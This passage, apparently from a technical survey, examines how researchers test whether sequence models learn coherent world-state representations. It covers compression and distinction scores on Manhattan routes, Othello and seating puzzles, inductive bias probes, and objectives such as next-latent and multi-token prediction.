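The *Myhill–Nerode boundary* between two states is the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second only at their last symbol. In the walk on five positions, "left, left" and "right, left, left, left" are both in the boundary between positions 3 and 2. No single move is in it, because both positions allow all three moves.

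For two histories, let $B$ be the true boundary between the states they reach and $B_m$ the boundary implied by the model's own acceptances. Vafa, Chen and colleagues calculate three scores:

- **Distinction recall** is the share of $B$ that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
- **Distinction precision** is the share of $B_m$ that is in fact legal after the first history and illegal after the second.
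- **Compression** uses two histories that reach the same state, so $B$ is empty. A pair scores 1 if $B_m$ is also empty and 0 if it contains anything.

The Connect-4 model above treats all histories alike, so it has a perfect compression score of 1 but a distinction recall of 0 for every pair of boards. A high compression score therefore means little unless distinction is also high.

These scores don't measure how many internal states a model has. The ten-state and fourteen-state networks for the five-position walk would score 1 on all of them, because their redundant states never affect an output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) objects to judging models by their outputs for a similar reason, because a program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the move sequence in a table, and few people would say it had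 a model of the game. In automata terms, that table is the full tree of histories, which is the most redundant machine possible, and it would pass these output tests too.

Every compression failure is also an error. Two future-equivalent histories have the same legal continuations, so if the model accepts a continuation after only one of them, it is wrong about one of the two. The test detects irrelevant history only when that history changes which continuations the model accepts.

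### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A training sequence gives the origin and destination, then the direction of each turn, then an end symbol. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

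They built three training sets:

- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides.
- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million routes that are shortest under one of 50 random patterns of traffic.
- **Random walks:** 91 million routes that choose a street at random at every intersection.

The compression test starts from a state and uses random backward walks to get two histories of equal length that lead to it. It then samples 30 complete continuations from the model after one history and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other.

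| Training data | Top prediction is a legal turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model separates different states almost perfectly, but for half the states it accepts different continuations after equivalent histories. The linear probe finds the right intersection 99% of the time in the same model. As with the board probes, other details of the history can still affect the output when the state is decodable.

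The two shortest-path models score much worse, though they are good at their own task. On new pairs of origin and destination, 97% of the first model's routes were the true shortest route. Their scores are low partly because the tests compare a model with the street map, on which any turn into an existing street is legal. A model trained on efficient routes should give a very low probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) similarly argue in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that training a chess model on strong games doesn't allow it to tell illegal moves from bad ones.

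The traffic patterns add another complication, because the turns a route has taken so far help predict which of the 50 patterns produced it and therefore where it goes next. In the noisy data, two histories that reach the same state on the map can have different likely continuations, and a good predictor should distinguish them.

The random-walk model's compression failures, however, are real failures to ignore irrelevant history. Once we know the intersection, the destination and the number of turns so far, the earlier route has no influence on what follows. The number of turns matters because no walk is longer than 100 turns, but the two histories being compared always have the same length.

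### How bad is a score of 0.50?

The compression test is strict, because a pair of histories fails if there is a single disagreement anywhere in 30 continuations. If each continuation had 50 turns, there would be 1,500 checks per pair, and a disagreement rate of about one in 2,200 would fail half of all pairs, assuming disagreements were independent. Vafa, Chen and colleagues also scored continuations of a fixed length, and the random-walk model's compression was 100% when they looked only one turn ahead. The model nearly always accepts the same next turn after equivalent histories, and the differences appear in later turns.

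The cutoff matters too. Imagine that a legal turn has a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other. The model accepts it once and rejects it once, and the pair fails, though the predictions are practically the same and the internal states behind them may be as well. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tried several cutoffs on smaller samples. These are the scores for the random-walk model:

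| Cutoff $\epsilon$ | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest cutoff, the model accepts so many illegal turns that it rejects almost nothing, and distinction recall collapses. At 0.0001, it does well on both distinction scores and passes compression for nearly four fifths of the states, a much milder failure than the headline figure suggests. Vafa, Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model's picture of the city is incoherent at every cutoff, and no cutoff does give a perfect score on all three measures. Accepting the most likely turns until their probabilities add up to 99.9%, instead of using a cutoff, gives 0.73 for compression and 1.00 for both distinction scores.

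The figure of 0.50 also comes from a model that saw its training data only once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) found that one pass was not enough for training to converge. An ordinary transformer trained for six passes scored 0.65 on that paper's version of the test.

### Detours and the reconstructed map

Detours provide evidence that doesn't depend on any cutoff. Vafa, Chen and colleagues had each model generate a route, and at each turn they had a fixed probability of replacing its choice with a random legal turn. They then counted the routes that stayed legal and reached the destination.

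With no detours, all three models succeeded at least 96% of the time. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the shortest-path model fell to 69%. Its training routes average about 38 turns, so roughly a third of the routes should have contained at least one detour, which is about the share that failed. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to ruin most routes that had one. With a 10% chance, this model succeeded 8% of the time and the noisy-path model 3%. The random-walk model still succeeded 97% of the time when half of all turns were detours, and 74% when three quarters were.

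A model trained only on shortest paths gets no examples of routes that have gone wrong, so nothing in training shapes its state after a detour. The random-walk model was trained on all sorts of wandering routes, and it fails only when detours are very frequent. This is consistent with the milder reading of its compression score.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues also drew a map from each model's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not otherwise continue. The random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They then took a set of correct routes and mislabelled turns at random in as many routes as the model gets wrong, and the resulting map was much cleaner. So the model's mistakes are not random. They could still come from a model that represents the streets correctly but sometimes loses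 track of its location. Its next turns would then be legal elsewhere in the city, and the drawing procedure would have to add a false street to fit them.

### Othello and seating puzzles

The type of training data made an even bigger difference in Othello. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested two networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained, one on random legal games and the other on championship games. The random-game network scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The championship network scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10% of the predicted moves with random legal ones, 97% of the random-game network's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the championship network's.

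As in Manhattan, some of the championship network's poor scores may be due to the low probabilities it gives to bad but legal moves. This can't explain the detour result, where the network's top choice was an illegal move.

Nanda and colleagues used probes to read from Othello-GPT's vectors which discs the last move had flipped. The board alone doesn't generally reveal this, so the vectors differ between histories that reach the same board. But the compression score of 0.98 indicates that these differences almost never affect which moves the network accepts. The test pairs came from boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached by different routes. This happens mostly in the opening, so the score is weak evidence about the middle of the game.

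The same study tested eight language models current in 2024 on puzzles about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far still allow. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Across all eight models, compression ranged from 0.08 to 0.53 and recall from 0.18 to 0.57.

This result is hard to interpret because the test is so strict. A pair of prompts failed if the model's answers differed on any of five further statements, so a model that always worked from the right state but made random mistakes on 16% of the questions would also score about 0.21. The puzzles show that these models were unreliable at judging whether a statement was still possible, but not that they kept separate states for equivalent prompts.

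### Testing without a cutoff

Balogh and Jelasity object that the cutoff is ad hoc and that the method requires the environment to be a finite automaton. They instead search for a legal history after which the model's top prediction is illegal. A single such history proves that the model is wrong, whatever probabilities it gave to other moves.

They trained 24 chess networks, using six sets of games and four training objectives, and played against each from 1,000 openings. Their strongest opponent always chose the legal move that maximized the network's probability of making a particular illegal reply. Against a network trained on ten million random games with the ordinary next-token objective, this opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games. An opponent that moved at random did so in 67% of games. One that used the adversarial detours of Vafa, Chen and colleagues, choosing the legal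 move to which the network gave the lowest probability, did so in 52%. In ordinary testing, networks trained on the larger sets of games had predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time.

In Balogh and Jelasity's comparison of training data, the network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in only about 39% of games against the strongest opponent when play started from openings in its training data. The figure rose to 86% when play started after 60 random legal moves. The lower figure made this network look safer than the random-game network, which at first seems to contradict the results from Manhattan and Othello. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a network trained on good games steers play towards familiar positions, which hides how poorly it handles other positions.

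This method finds illegal predictions but doesn't classify them, so it can't distinguish a network that has merged two different positions from one that treats equivalent histories differently. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) keeps information about the type of error by comparing the position a model predicts with the true one. Precision and recall measure how far the legal move sequences of a given length from the two positions overlap, so a misplaced piece counts only if it changes which of those sequences are legal.

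### Fine-tuning on random functions of the state

The tests so far concern the task a model was trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues instead examine how a model generalizes when it learns something new, with a method they call an *inductive bias probe*. (It trains the whole network further, unlike the probes in earlier sections.)

For the five-position walk, the test labels each position 0 or 1 by coin flip. It fine-tunes the model on 100 histories to predict the label of the position each one reaches, then has the model label new histories. The test repeats this with 100 different sets of coin flips. Because the correct labels change from set to set, the test measures how often the model gives two histories the same label. A model that generalizes by position will always give the same label to two walks that end at position 3, but will give the same label to walks that end at positions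 3 and 4 only about half the time.

If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the answer to history $x$ after fine-tuning on data set $D$, the two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \text{same state}\big], \qquad \text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \text{different states}\big].$$

R-IB measures whether the model respects states, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues rescale both scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A low R-IB suggests that the model splits states, and a low D-IB suggests that it merges them.

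The comparison covers five architectures, including the state space models Mamba and Mamba-2. Each table cell gives the score for a network fine-tuned from random weights, followed by the score for one already trained to predict the next move before fine-tuning.

| Network | Walk: R-IB | Walk: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
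| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the walk, pretraining raised R-IB for every architecture and D-IB for all but the transformer, which ended with the lowest score on both measures. All the models did well with two positions and worse as the line grew longer. We would expect this ranking, because a recurrent network or state space model has to carry the position forward, while a transformer can recompute it.

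All five top predictions on the walk were legal 100% of the time, but that is weak evidence that the models had learned the walk. "Stay" is legal everywhere, so a model that always predicted "stay" would do equally well.

The Othello results are harder to accept at face value, because the transformer evidently learned something useful about the board that R-IB and D-IB did not measure. Pretraining on 20 million games left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, so by these measures it was no better at using the board than a transformer with random weights. But when Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on ordinary functions of the board, pretraining helped every architecture on every task. The pretrained transformer judged which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% when fine-tuned from random weights.

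One reason may be that all the histories came from 210 openings that play the same ten moves in different orders. Even a network with random weights could give similar answers to histories that share a board, just because they contain the same moves. Another reason may be that 100 labelled examples don't cover every board. If a model gives the same default answer for every unlabelled board, its D-IB drops even if it tells those boards apart.

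Vafa, Chang and colleagues report that models with better scores also transfer better to these functions of the board. They combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report its correlations with accuracy on the three tasks as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes but negative signs, so a higher ratio went with worse transfer. The main cause is the simple recurrent network with random weights, which has by far the highest ratio, about 23, and is among the worst at all three tasks. These figures don't support using the scores to predict transfer.

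### A dispute about planets

In the best-known experiment from the 2025 study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, its predictions fitted a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure largely to the set-up. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it had to learn from the data which tokens stood for nearby values, and it learned this only roughly. They replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training. Transformers that saw the last 100 positions then represented the shape of the orbit, which a linear probe recovered with an $R^2$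 of about 0.998. Transformers that saw only the last two positions represented the force instead, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999.

If the sun's mass is fixed, a planet's position and velocity determine its orbit, and its position, orbit and direction of travel determine its velocity. The two descriptions therefore merge the same histories, and both can be correct summaries. They differ only in which quantities are easy to read off. A model can therefore have the right states and still generalize badly to a new quantity such as force, because fine-tuning on a few examples favours whatever is prominent in the model's vectors. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used linear probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, and their reply doesn't address the walk or Othello.

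### Grouping states by their legal next moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues also investigated which states the models confuse. They suspected that training a model to predict the next move leads it to group states that allow the same moves, so they split D-IB into two parts. One part covers pairs of different states with the same legal moves, such as positions 2 and 3 of the walk, and the other covers pairs with different legal moves, such as positions 1 and 2.

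The first score was lower than the second for all five architectures in both environments. The transformer scored 0.63 against 0.71 on the walk and 0.46 against 0.63 in Othello. Mamba scored 0.76 against 0.93 on the walk and 0.49 against 0.73 in Othello. Vafa, Chang and colleagues report that all the gaps are statistically significant. When they fine-tuned models to output the whole Othello board, the predicted board often had some wrong squares but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board.

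This kind of grouping is too coarse. A model that gives the same outputs for positions 2, 3 and 4 groups them as Moore's algorithm does after only its first round.

A model that simply confused neighbouring positions would produce the same gap in the walk, because positions with the same legal moves are also closer together. Positions 2, 3 and 4, which have the same legal moves, are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs with different legal moves average 2.3. A fairer test would compare pairs at equal distances, such as the pair 2 and 3 with the pair 1 and 2. In Othello, too, boards with the same legal moves probably tend to look alike.

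Research on training supports the explanation based on next moves. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained a transformer on random Othello games and divided the squares in each position into those that affect the legal next moves and those that don't. Linear probes decoded the relevant squares more accurately than the others in every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

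To find out why, they repeated the training run exactly and split each weight update into three parts. For the vector at a given position, the *direct* part comes from the next prediction made there. The *pre-cached* part comes from later predictions that attend to the vector. The *shared* part comes from computations that bypass the vector but use the same weights, which a transformer applies at every position. They then measured how far each part moved the network towards its final representation of a square.

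For relevant squares, the direct part had a clearly positive influence, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 12.4. For irrelevant squares, its interval was −4.7 to 2.7, so it may have had no influence. But the pre-cached part (0.6 to 3.1) and the shared part (2.9 to 9.9) still helped the network learn the irrelevant squares. A disc that doesn't matter now may matter in three moves, and the same disc matters immediately in another game. The network therefore still distinguishes boards with the same next moves, though less sharply than boards with different next moves, so it doesn't fully merge them.

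### Too little merging and too much

The two studies by Vafa and colleagues seem to disagree. In the first, the random-walk model distinguishes nearly all states but merges too few histories. In the second, models treat equivalent histories differently and also treat different states alike.

Part of the difference comes from the pairs they test. Two states drawn at random from Manhattan's 21 million usually have intersections in different parts of the city and different destinations, so a model can separate them without precise knowledge of either. Hard-to-separate pairs, such as neighbouring intersections with the same exits and the same destination, are rarely drawn. A model with a distinction score of 0.99 could still wrongly merge many of them. The second study selects the pairs most likely to cause errors.

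To predict a walk correctly, a recurrent network must give positions 2, 3 and 4 different hidden vectors. But after fine-tuning on 100 examples, it can still give those positions the same label, and it may well do so if the vectors are close together. A network can therefore have every state it needs and still get a low D-IB.

The amount of fine-tuning can reverse the conclusion. After fine-tuning on 10 labelled examples, the Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36, which suggests too much merging. With 500 examples, the scores were 0.58 and 0.85, which suggests too little. The pretrained network was the same in both cases, so the scores can't directly measure how many states it had.

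Comparing internal activity avoids both the cutoff and the fine-tuning. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) redefines compression as the overlap between the neurons that two prompts activate when they lead to the same state, and distinction as the lack of overlap when they lead to different states. It concludes that transformers that write out intermediate steps recover the automaton. Unlike the output tests, this comparison can detect redundant states in a model that makes no mistakes. Researchers must still decide how much overlap counts as one state, and the comparison ignores differences in how strongly the shared neurons respond.

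## How training data and objectives change the amount of merging

Networks trained on random Othello games or random Manhattan routes handled detours far better than networks trained on expert games or shortest routes. A transformer's internal states therefore depend on its training data as well as its architecture, and they may also depend on the training objective. Attention can look up any earlier token when needed, so next-token prediction puts little pressure on a transformer to summarize its history at every position. Researchers have tried several objectives that add this pressure.

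### What next-token training leaves open

In *The Belief State Transformer*, Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove that a perfect next-token predictor need not have a belief state in the vector its output layer reads. Their example has two equally likely strings, ACA and BCB. The next symbol is C after either A or B, so the predictor can use the same vector for both. It then uses different vectors for AC and BC, which have different endings. All its predictions are correct, but the vector after the first symbol is too coarse to predict the last one, because it merges A and B, which are next-token-equivalent but not future-equivalent.

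A transformer can do this because attention at the second position has access to the first symbol. A recurrent network could not, because reading C would map the shared vector to a single new vector.

The theorem shows that such predictors exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. The transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on groups of three bits did separate histories with the same next-token distribution, but only when all its layers were considered together. Hu and colleagues describe this as a non-compact representation of belief states.

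A model trained to predict several future tokens can still merge different states if it predicts each token separately. Hu and colleagues show this with the four equally likely strings DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. The last two symbols are the same after D and different after S, but in both cases each symbol on its own is equally likely to be A or B. A model can therefore give D and S the same vector and still predict each position as well as possible.

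### Predicting backwards from the end

Hu and colleagues' alternative has two encoders, one for the beginning of a string and one for its end. The model uses the encoders' two vectors to predict the token that follows the beginning and the token that precedes the end. It trains on many ways of dividing each string, including ones where the end is empty.

They prove that if all these predictions are correct, the vector for the beginning is a belief state. Given this vector and an empty end, the model can predict the string's last token. It can then add that token to the end and predict the one before, and so on until it has generated the whole continuation. Its only information about the past comes from the vector for the beginning, so that vector must contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future.

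Hu and colleagues tested the two-encoder model on star graphs, where several separate paths lead out from a central node. The input lists the edges in random order and names a goal at the end of one path, and the model has to write the route from the centre. Only the first step is difficult, because every later node has a single way forward. Ordinary transformers learned to follow a path but chose the first step at random, so with five paths they succeeded at most a fifth of the time. The two-encoder model solved all three types of graph tested. Removing either the second encoder or the backward prediction reduced it to guessing.

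Probes could recover every future token from this model's first hidden state, but not from the ordinary transformer's. This model's state also contained more information about the list of edges. Hu and colleagues note that a belief state doesn't need the complete list. Once the model knows the correct route, the edges on the other paths don't affect what it has to write. Hu and colleagues call the belief state compact, but it can contain superfluous information, and their theorem sets no upper limit on how much.

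### Predicting the next hidden state

In November 2025, Teoh and colleagues proposed a cheaper objective, Next-Latent Prediction, which needs only one transformer. It adds a small network, called the dynamics model, during training. This network receives the transformer's final-layer vector $h_t$ and the actual next token $x_{t+1}$, and predicts the transformer's next vector:

$$\hat h_{t+1} = h_t + f(h_t, x_{t+1}).$$

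The dynamics model can also run for several steps, using its own predicted vectors and the correct tokens. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

- **Next-token loss:** the usual penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability.
- **Hidden-state loss:** the distance between the predicted vector $\hat h_{t+1}$ and the actual vector $h_{t+1}$.
- **Distribution loss:** the difference between the token probabilities that the output layer computes from $\hat h_{t+1}$ and from $h_{t+1}$.

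After training, the transformer runs as usual without the dynamics model.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the hidden-state loss. Ordinary training gave 33.1% accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose to 38.2% with only the distribution loss added, 50.7% with only the hidden-state loss added, and 54.8% with both.

Teoh and colleagues prove that $h_t$ is a belief state if the next-token probabilities and the predicted vectors are both exactly right. The output layer can generate a token from $h_t$, the dynamics model can compute the next vector from $h_t$ and that token, and repeating these steps generates the whole future. In the ACA and BCB example, a model that used one vector for both A and B could not predict the next vector correctly in both cases, because the dynamics model would have to produce two different vectors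 from the same vector and the same token C.

A recurrent network meets this condition automatically. The new objective trains a transformer's final vectors to meet it too, without restricting the transformer's attention. In Rayworld, by contrast, an unpredictable viewpoint improved edits only when the network's access to the past was limited to a single vector.

### Sufficient is not minimal

The theorem rules out representations that are too coarse, but not redundant ones. The recurrent unit that records every parity history in the base-3 digits of a single number has a separate state for each history, yet it satisfies both conditions. A dynamics model can calculate the unit's next value exactly, and a suitable output layer can compute the parity from the digits.

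The hidden-state loss doesn't directly remove information either, because training treats $h_{t+1}$ as a fixed target. If attention brings in a detail at position $t+1$ that $h_t$ lacks, this loss pushes $h_t$ to include it earlier. Any pressure towards simpler vectors has to be indirect, for example because a small dynamics model may predict complicated vectors poorly.

Teoh and colleagues hold the target fixed to prevent collapse, in which the vectors lose their information. In *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, Hong (2026) analyses the extreme case, in which every history has the same vector. Predicting the next vector is then trivial, but the token predictions can be no better than the overall token frequencies. A small hidden-state loss can therefore result from too much merging, which only the next-token loss would reveal.

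Hong also shows that a model can predict the next token perfectly while carrying a variable that does not affect its output. In Hong's example, the variable drifts randomly. Next-latent training would have even more difficulty eliminating a running count of some irrelevant symbol, because the dynamics model could update the count perfectly from the next token.

### Four objectives in Manhattan

Teoh and colleagues compared next-latent training with three other objectives on the random Manhattan routes. Ordinary training predicts only the next token. Multi-token prediction also predicts later tokens, each separately. Joint multi-token prediction gives the model the correct intermediate tokens when it predicts a later one, so the model learns the joint probabilities of short sequences and would have to distinguish D from S in the example above. Next-latent training and both multi-token objectives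 predicted up to eight steps ahead.

The compression and detour tests follow the original Manhattan study. In the detour test, random legal turns replace 75% of the model's choices. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the hidden vectors occupy, giving less weight to directions in which they vary little.

| Objective | Compression | Effective rank | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
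| Next token | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87% |
| Next-latent | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

All four models predicted legal next turns 100% of the time. They used the same routes and essentially the same transformer, so the differences in compression suggest that poor merging isn't a fixed property of the architecture. But the improvement from 0.65 to 0.71 is modest, and Teoh and colleagues don't report distinction scores or how much the scores vary between training runs. Without distinction scores, it's harder to rule out excessive merging, which can also raise compression. The next-latent model's strong detour result makes excessive merging an unlikely explanation for its compression score.

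The joint objective has the lowest compression score, although it too can guarantee belief states. Teoh and colleagues prove this for environments where the probabilities of the next few tokens, which the model predicts jointly, determine the probabilities of all later tokens. Even if Manhattan meets this condition, the proof guarantees only that the vector contains enough information, and the model may still keep information it doesn't need.

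The 0.65 for ordinary training is not directly comparable with the 0.50 in the original study. Teoh and colleagues trained for longer, used 48 narrower layers instead of 12, and limited the test to destinations within 50 steps instead of 100. They found that the extra depth helped considerably, so longer training does not explain the whole increase.

### Fewer dimensions without more merging

Multi-token prediction cut the effective rank by almost two thirds but left compression unchanged. The rank comparison is somewhat uncertain because Teoh and colleagues measured the two multi-token models at different points in the network from the other two. More generally, a lower rank need not mean more merging.

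Suppose a network's vectors vary equally in two perpendicular directions, which gives an effective rank of 2. Stretching one direction by a factor of ten lowers the effective rank to about 1.36, because most of the variation now lies along that direction. Vectors that were different remain different, and the output layer can undo the stretch. Hong proves that any invertible linear change to the vectors leaves the token predictions unchanged if the output layer changes to match. Effective rank can therefore rise or fall while the same histories share a state.

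Distances between vectors have the same weakness. When Teoh and colleagues trained a larger language model, the hidden-state loss rose late in training while the dynamics model's token predictions kept improving. They suggest that the scale or arrangement of the vectors may have changed.

Work on recurrent networks gives another reason not to infer a small state space from a few important directions. In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) studied a network that simulates two moving objects using a state of 192 numbers. A single change along four directions can alter an object's simulated velocity over the next 12 steps. After one step, however, at most 14% of the resulting difference still lay in those four directions. At least 87% lay in the trajectory-dependent directions to which the network's updates had carried them. The difference stayed concentrated in a few directions at each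 step, but no fixed set of four contained it over time.

Teoh and colleagues found a better sign of merging when they ran the dynamics model by itself as a recurrent network. They trained a two-layer transformer and its dynamics model on sequences of 12 even permutations of five objects. The transformer failed on sequences of 36, but the dynamics model, which took only its first hidden state from the transformer, was more than 95% accurate on them. If every history led to a separate state, the dynamics model would have no trained transitions after the twelfth permutation. Its success suggests that longer histories lead back to regions of the vector space reached during training, although each of the 60 possible arrangements could still have several regions.

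### Does multi-token prediction compress beliefs?

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism by which multi-token prediction could merge states. If two histories have the same token several steps ahead, training the model to predict that token pulls the model's vectors for the two histories together. The paper derives this from a linear approximation of training.

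Two histories that share one future token aren't necessarily future-equivalent. Zhong and colleagues trained a small linear model on the paths A→C→E and B→D→E. Training it to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the transition from A to D, which never occurs in the data. C and D both lead to E, so learning to predict E from one also affected the other.

They then trained transformers to find routes through 100-node graphs and measured what they call "belief compression", the average similarity between the hidden vectors of two paths that have the same goal and reach the same position at the next step. Two such paths may currently be at different positions, so they are not always future-equivalent. The other rows in this table are control groups, and each cell shows how much cosine similarity changes when the model predicts four tokens instead of one.

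| Pairs of paths | Random graph | Street graph |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal, same next position | 0.29 → 0.44 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| Same goal, different next position | 0.11 → 0.30 | 0.09 → 0.12 |
| Different goals, same next position | 0.09 → 0.15 | 0.10 → 0.09 |
| Both different | 0.01 → 0.08 | 0.03 → 0.03 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the control groups changed only slightly. This is true of the street graph, where similarity rose largely for pairs with the same goal and the same next position. On the random graph, however, similarity rose by 0.19 for paths with the same goal but different next positions, more than the 0.15 rise for matching pairs. Multi-token training on that graph mostly grouped paths by their goal, including paths that the model has to distinguish.

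This grouping made illegal moves slightly more likely. On the random graph, the total probability of legal moves fell from 0.995 to 0.985, and the probability of an illegal shortcut towards a shared future token rose about fourfold, from 0.000027 to 0.000104. Zhong and colleagues reduced the shortcut probability to 0.000063 by also training the model to make its predicted vectors match the ones it later computed, much as next-latent training does.

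Zhong and colleagues also tested their models on the shortest Manhattan routes. Predicting eight tokens instead of one raised the similarity between vectors for the same state from 0.69 to 0.82, but compression rose from 0.108 to 0.114, which is within the reported uncertainty of 0.011. Distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.293. The compression and distinction scores are hard to interpret on shortest-route data, where a good model avoids many legal turns. Still, bringing the vectors closer together made little difference to whether the model accepted the same continuations. They don't report how similar the vectors for different states were here, so all the vectors may have become more alike.

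### Next-latent training in language models

Researchers have no ground truth for which histories are equivalent in ordinary language, so studies of larger models measure how well the models perform instead. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Next-latent training with a two-step horizon raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks only from 58.8% to 59.2%, and it made next-token prediction slightly worse.

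The clearer gain was in speed. Text generation was up to 3.3 times as fast when the dynamics model drafted several tokens and the transformer checked them together. On books, the transformer accepted an average of 4.9 drafted tokens at a time, although training covered predictions only two steps ahead. A single vector therefore contained useful information about several future tokens, but this does not show that the vector is minimal.

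In *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026) added a second dynamics model that predicts a summary of several vectors further ahead. Their models, which had about a billion parameters, solved 8.8% of programming problems on the first attempt with ordinary training, 9.2% with multi-token prediction, 10.6% with next-latent training and 11.3% with the second dynamics model.

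*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) reports that the objective also helped models trained on as few as 10 million words. It helped them account for human reading measures and improved their results on five of seven language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning. Changing the architecture mattered more than the objective for grammar.

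Other researchers have adapted parts of the method. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Predictive Embeddings* (2026) uses the hidden-state loss to make a model's final vector a better summary of its input. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) changes multi-token training so that the model learns from its own next-token probabilities instead of single correct tokens, which is also how the distribution loss works. The benefits of these changes could come from richer training signals, whether or not the models merge equivalent histories.

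### When redundancy helps

If the minimal state contains everything needed to predict the future, giving a network only that state should make learning easier. Xu, Maasch and Gan (2026), in *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States*, tested this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. They start with a graph of which past and present variables influence later ones, and use it to construct a state with enough of these variables to choose actions as well as possible. They prove that the state is minimal in the sense that removing any variable would make it insufficient in some environment with the same graph.

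Neural networks that received only this minimal state often learned no better than networks given ordinary inputs, and sometimes worse. Xu and colleagues then gave the networks histories of several lengths at once and added a layer that learned which parts to keep. This worked better than either the minimal state or a history of one fixed length. A version that always kept the minimal state but could add other variables did as well or better.

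This is good evidence that a minimal input isn't always the easiest to learn from. It doesn't show that redundant internal states are useful, because a network can receive redundant inputs and still merge equivalent histories. Xu and colleagues' state is also minimal in a different sense from the minimal automaton. It contains the fewest variables, but different values of those variables can still lead to the same future. The better method adds a selection layer as well as more history, so the history may not account for all of the improvement.

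Xu and colleagues suggest that redundancy gives a network more ways to build a useful representation. They point to earlier findings that reinforcement learning can improve when agents receive higher-dimensional inputs, several views of the same scene or randomly altered images. An irrelevant detail can also make a relevant one easier to compute. For example, Othello-GPT's record of recently flipped discs seems to help it compute the state of the board.

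Extra states are most harmful when a learner has to learn separately what follows each one. When a method keeps a table with one entry per state, splitting a state into ten leaves each new entry with about a tenth of the original state's data. Van Rossem and Saxe's tree-like networks had a similar problem with longer strings, and the transformers that counted 1s had it with rare counts.

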